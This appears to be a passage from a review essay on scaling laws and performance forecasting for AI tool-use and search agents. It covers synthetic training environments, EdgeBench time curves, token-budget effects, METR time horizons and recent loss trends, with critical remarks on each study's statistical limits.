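*Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (Szot, Abnar and colleagues, 2026), from Apple, gives the most detailed law for tool-using agents. It studies which mix of practice tasks produces the best agent. The researchers had a language model write 64 apps, such as shops and music players, each with a database and functions for the agent to call. The model also wrote tasks, such as placing an order, and code to check the results. The researchers then fine-tuned 849 Qwen3.5 models, with 2, 4, 9 or 27 billion parameters, on different selections of successful attempts at these tasks by a larger model, GLM-5.2.

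Their law predicts a score P from the make-up of the training data:

P = σ(c₀ + c_A log₂(A × S × D)) × σ(b₀ + b_T log₂ T)^ν

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shape. A is the number of apps, T the number of task instructions per app, S the number of starting databases for each instruction, and D the amount of data in each database, including irrelevant entries. The other symbols are constants fitted to the results. A score of 0 means this training brought no improvement, and a score of 1 means the model matched the best result of any trained model.

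The first factor sets a ceiling, which rises with more apps and more varied databases. The second determines how close the model gets to that ceiling as the number of tasks per app grows. For the 9B model, training on eight apps worked best with 64 to 512 tasks, but training on 64 apps was clearly best from 4,096 tasks on.

To test the law, the researchers fitted it without the quarter of runs that used the most training compute, then used it to predict their results. Some of these runs used 16 times as much compute as any run in the fit. The average error was 0.0285 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.1706 for a law based only on the number of tasks. This is strong evidence that the mix of training data has predictable effects, at least for data from this one program.

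The law does not include model size. The researchers fitted the constants separately for each of the four models, and the constants follow no pattern that would predict their values for a fifth model. The exponent ν, for example, is 20 for the 2B model, 1.67 for 4B, 1.46 for 9B and 0.05 for 27B. The law also does not relate model size to task difficulty, because D describes the training databases and not the test tasks.

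The published scores allow a small test of this kind. AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, has a Normal set of 168 tasks and a Challenge set of 417. The table shows scores for the 4B and 27B models before training and after four passes through all the data.

| AppWorld set | Training | 4B | 27B | Gap in points | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Before | 47.5% | 81.8% | 34 | 1.6 |
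| Challenge | Before | 14.7% | 61.5% | 47 | 2.2 |
| Normal | After | 81.0% | 90.6% | 10 | 0.8 |
| Challenge | After | 66.4% | 81.5% | 15 | 0.8 |

Before training, the larger model's advantage was greater on the harder tasks. After training, its advantage in log-odds was the same on the Normal and Challenge sets. With a smaller amount of well-chosen data, the gap was 1.6 on Normal and 1.3 on Challenge, the harder set. The small model's trouble with hard tasks therefore seems to have come partly from too little training.

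There are only two levels of difficulty, and the scores before training may reflect more than ability. The 9B model scored slightly lower than the 4B model on the Normal set, and the harness limited each turn to 4,096 tokens, including reasoning, which could lower the scores of models that reason at length. The training runs were also short, typically with about eight function calls, and Szot and colleagues say their tasks involve little searching through long documents.

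### Smooth curves over many tasks

Some laws describe how an agent improves while it works. For *EdgeBench* (2026), ByteDance's Seed team gave five leading models at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks in areas such as science, software and games. The agents could test their work and submit it repeatedly for feedback. Averaged over the tasks, the best score so far followed the curve

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

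where t is the time spent, S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time needed to reach half the ceiling, and β controls how sharply the score rises. With β = 1, an agent reaches 50% of its ceiling at t_mid, 67% after twice as long and 80% after four times as long.

The average R² was 0.998, where 1 would mean that the curve accounts for all the variation in the data. These data are easier to fit closely because a best-so-far score can never fall and the averages combine many tasks and repeated runs. Three other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well, with typical errors of about 0.40 points compared with 0.39. A curve fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the rest to within a point, but scores rose little after that. Claude Opus 4.8's average rose only from 48.1 at six hours to 51.3 at twelve.

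The team theorizes that the curve has this shape because each solved part of a task helps the agent solve the parts connected to it. Progress is slow at first, when the agent has little to build on, and slows again near the end because little remains to be solved. They expect the law to fail when a task has a strong bottleneck, and many searches have one. In the footbridge example, the agent can't make progress on the firm's engineers until it finds the firm.

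EdgeBench also provides little evidence about the effect of model size. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has more than twice as many total parameters as GLM-5.1, but it finished with a score of 31.0 to GLM's 37.4. Even after 12 hours, DeepSeek scored below the 39.0 that Opus, the leader, reached in two.

Individual EdgeBench tasks often showed long plateaus and sudden jumps. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues examined the same contrast between individual tasks and the average as agents are allowed more tokens. In recent evaluations, the average success rate rises linearly with the logarithm of the token limit, while success on a single task follows an S-curve.

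An agent's average success rate can rise steadily with its token budget even though each task goes straight from failure to success. Suppose an agent can solve the easiest of ten tasks with 10,000 tokens, and each of the others takes twice as many tokens as the one before. Each doubling of the budget then adds one solved task, which raises the average by 10 percentage points.

Success also rises more sharply with the token budget in a single long run than across repeated attempts. If every attempt has the same small chance of success, raising the chance of solving a task from 10% to 90% takes about 22 times as many attempts. Jorgensen and colleagues found that the tokens needed for success in a single run vary within a narrower range, so an agent that rarely succeeds at one budget may be reliable at a somewhat larger one.

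Researchers who evaluated models on 107 tasks, with a budget of 50 million tokens per run, concluded that new models solve new tasks that are hard to predict from older models' results. A small sample can still show that a model has improved. Statistical fits to 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens were enough to tell successive generations apart.

### Two task mixes with the same average

Suppose researchers test 4B, 8B and 16B models on 100 tasks, and the average success rates are 20%, 30% and 40%. Each doubling of size adds 10 points, and a straight line fits perfectly. The tasks could be either of these two mixes:

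| Model | Mix 1: 100 similar tasks | Mix 2: 40 short lookups | Mix 2: 60 long searches | Average of either mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 20% | 50% | 0% | 20% |
| 8B | 30% | 75% | 0% | 30% |
| 16B | 40% | 100% | 0% | 40% |

The line predicts 50% for a 32B model. This is plausible for the first mix, because every task still has room for improvement. In the second, the lookups are already at 100%, so the average can't rise until a model starts to complete long searches, and the data don't show when that will happen. The 16B model from the second mix would score zero on a new benchmark of only long searches, despite its average of 40%.

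A high R² cannot distinguish these cases, because it measures only how well the curve fits the average. To predict success on harder searches, researchers would have to fit it separately at each search range and test the fit on a longer range they had left out. Szot and colleagues did something similar for training compute, but none of these laws has passed such a test for search range.

### How the budget affects comparisons

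A law fitted at one token budget may also fail at another. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues tested models released between April 2025 and April 2026 with far more tokens than evaluations usually allow. Their harness summarised an agent's history when it grew too long and let agents submit answers repeatedly.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain in points |
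|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early as the budget grew, while most later ones kept improving. A comparison at the usual budget would therefore understate the newer models' lead. Across the six benchmarks, newer models solved more tasks in at least two of five attempts and usually solved them more consistently. On three of the benchmarks, including FrontierMath, both improvements were clearly concentrated on harder tasks.

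The exact gains are uncertain, especially on FrontierMath, where the researchers used only 12 problems. A task also counted as solved if any of an agent's submissions was right, and in half of the main runs the agent learned whether each answer was correct, which is feedback a search agent rarely gets. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it.

These comparisons are between model generations, but a fixed budget could hide an advantage of size in the same way. The best evidence comes from *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), which rates agents at different token budgets with Elo, a scoring system from chess. A lead of 400 points means ten wins for every loss. Independent attempts gain exactly 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, because the best result is ten times as likely to come from a set of attempts ten times as large. In one continuous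 session, several agents gained faster than this at first, but all eventually gained more slowly. Four sizes of Qwen3.5 showed the same general pattern, so larger size did not remove the slowdown.

This may explain a disagreement about restarts. JafariRaviz and colleagues found that several short runs often beat one long run, but when Opus 4.8 was tested on 17 EdgeBench tasks, one 12-hour run averaged 43.0 and the best of six two-hour runs averaged 36.1. Continuing a run helps as long as the agent can build on what it has learned, and EdgeBench agents had detailed feedback and could save their work in files. Restarting becomes better once progress within a run slows enough.

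### Predicting agents from general capability

Scores on ordinary benchmarks might predict an agent's success even if loss can't. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested this with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six agent benchmarks, including web browsing and software engineering. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team, which gave 260 combinations after they excluded one model from two benchmarks because it was unavailable.

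Kim and colleagues fitted a formula with 20 parameters to the success rates. Its inputs included an index of each model's reasoning, coding and knowledge scores; the numbers of tools and agents; the success of a single agent; and measures of how the agents coordinated. On combinations left out of the fit, it explained an average of about 37% of the variation (R² = 0.373). A four-parameter formula with only the index and the numbers of tools and agents did almost as well (R² = 0.360). They also describe the full formula as the best on AIC, a measure that penalises extra parameters, but its AIC was the highest of the four versions, and lower values are better.

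Models that scored one standard deviation higher on the capability index had success rates about 13 points higher (plausible range 3 to 22), with no sign that this gain changed at higher levels. However, the index had a correlation of only 0.45 with the models' average success when working alone on these benchmarks, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation between models. This correlation is imprecise because it comes from nine models, but it suggests that general test scores are a rough guide to agent ability. Replacing the index with the models' average success when working alone raised R² to 0.413, though measuring that average requires running the agents first.

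The formula has not been tested on a new kind of task, because the fit used all six benchmarks. Each benchmark also has a different number of tools, so the apparent effect of tools could come from other differences between the benchmarks. The formula is better at predicting which arrangement of agents will work best, and it was right for 87% of the combinations left out of the fit. For web browsing, a team whose members shared their findings scored 34.7%, compared with 31.8% for one agent.

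### Time horizons are a trend over release dates

The best-known forecast of agent performance tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete, rather than their loss or size. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, defines a model's time horizon as the time a skilled person would need for a software task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure and found that it had been doubling about every seven months. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an update using models from 2024 and 2025 shortened the estimated doubling time to about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year instead of 3.3-fold. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (January 2026) gave the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, since overtaken, as 4 hours and 50 minutes.

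Successive models differ in data, post-training and harness as well as size, so a plot of horizon against release date is not a scaling law for model size. The trend would continue if developers trained models better without making them larger, and it could stop if they ran out of training ideas, even if models kept growing.

The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Extending a time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

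The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the assumptions about how long tasks take humans, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But if the human times were consistently off by as much as people differ from one another, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizon for Opus 4.5 could then be anywhere from about 2 to 11 hours.

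In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR also report that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure. Even a well-measured horizon on software tasks would not show how many pages an agent can search, because web searches give less feedback than software tasks do.

### What a faster fall in loss would mean for search

In a November 2026 analysis of 13 OpenAI models for METR, Cotra and Denain conclude that loss began to fall faster in February 2026. The probability a model typically gives to the correct next token had been rising by about 2% a year in relative terms, and it now rises by about 17% a year.

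The cause of the fall is uncertain. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research and unused computing power in quick succession. If so, part of the fall came from a one-off gain.

Loss broke its earlier trend, but two capability indexes, ECI and MCI, did not. In a research note of December 5, 2026, METR hypothesized that this happened because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If this is right, a model can become a much better predictor without improving as much at using a long run, which a search agent has to do.

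The test setup also affects whether progress seems to speed up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models on most of its measures, but not on WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows five submissions and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions.

The effect of a lower loss on search should depend on what caused it. If OpenAI's newer models are larger, they probably store more facts, which would help them guess answers and recognise promising links. If the improvement comes from better data or training methods at the same size, Li's tests of factual knowledge suggest a smaller gain in recall. Either way, fewer mistakes in reading and writing code could lengthen the horizon on tasks with known steps. The loss figures don't show whether a model will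 turn back from a bad route or try enough options before it stops.
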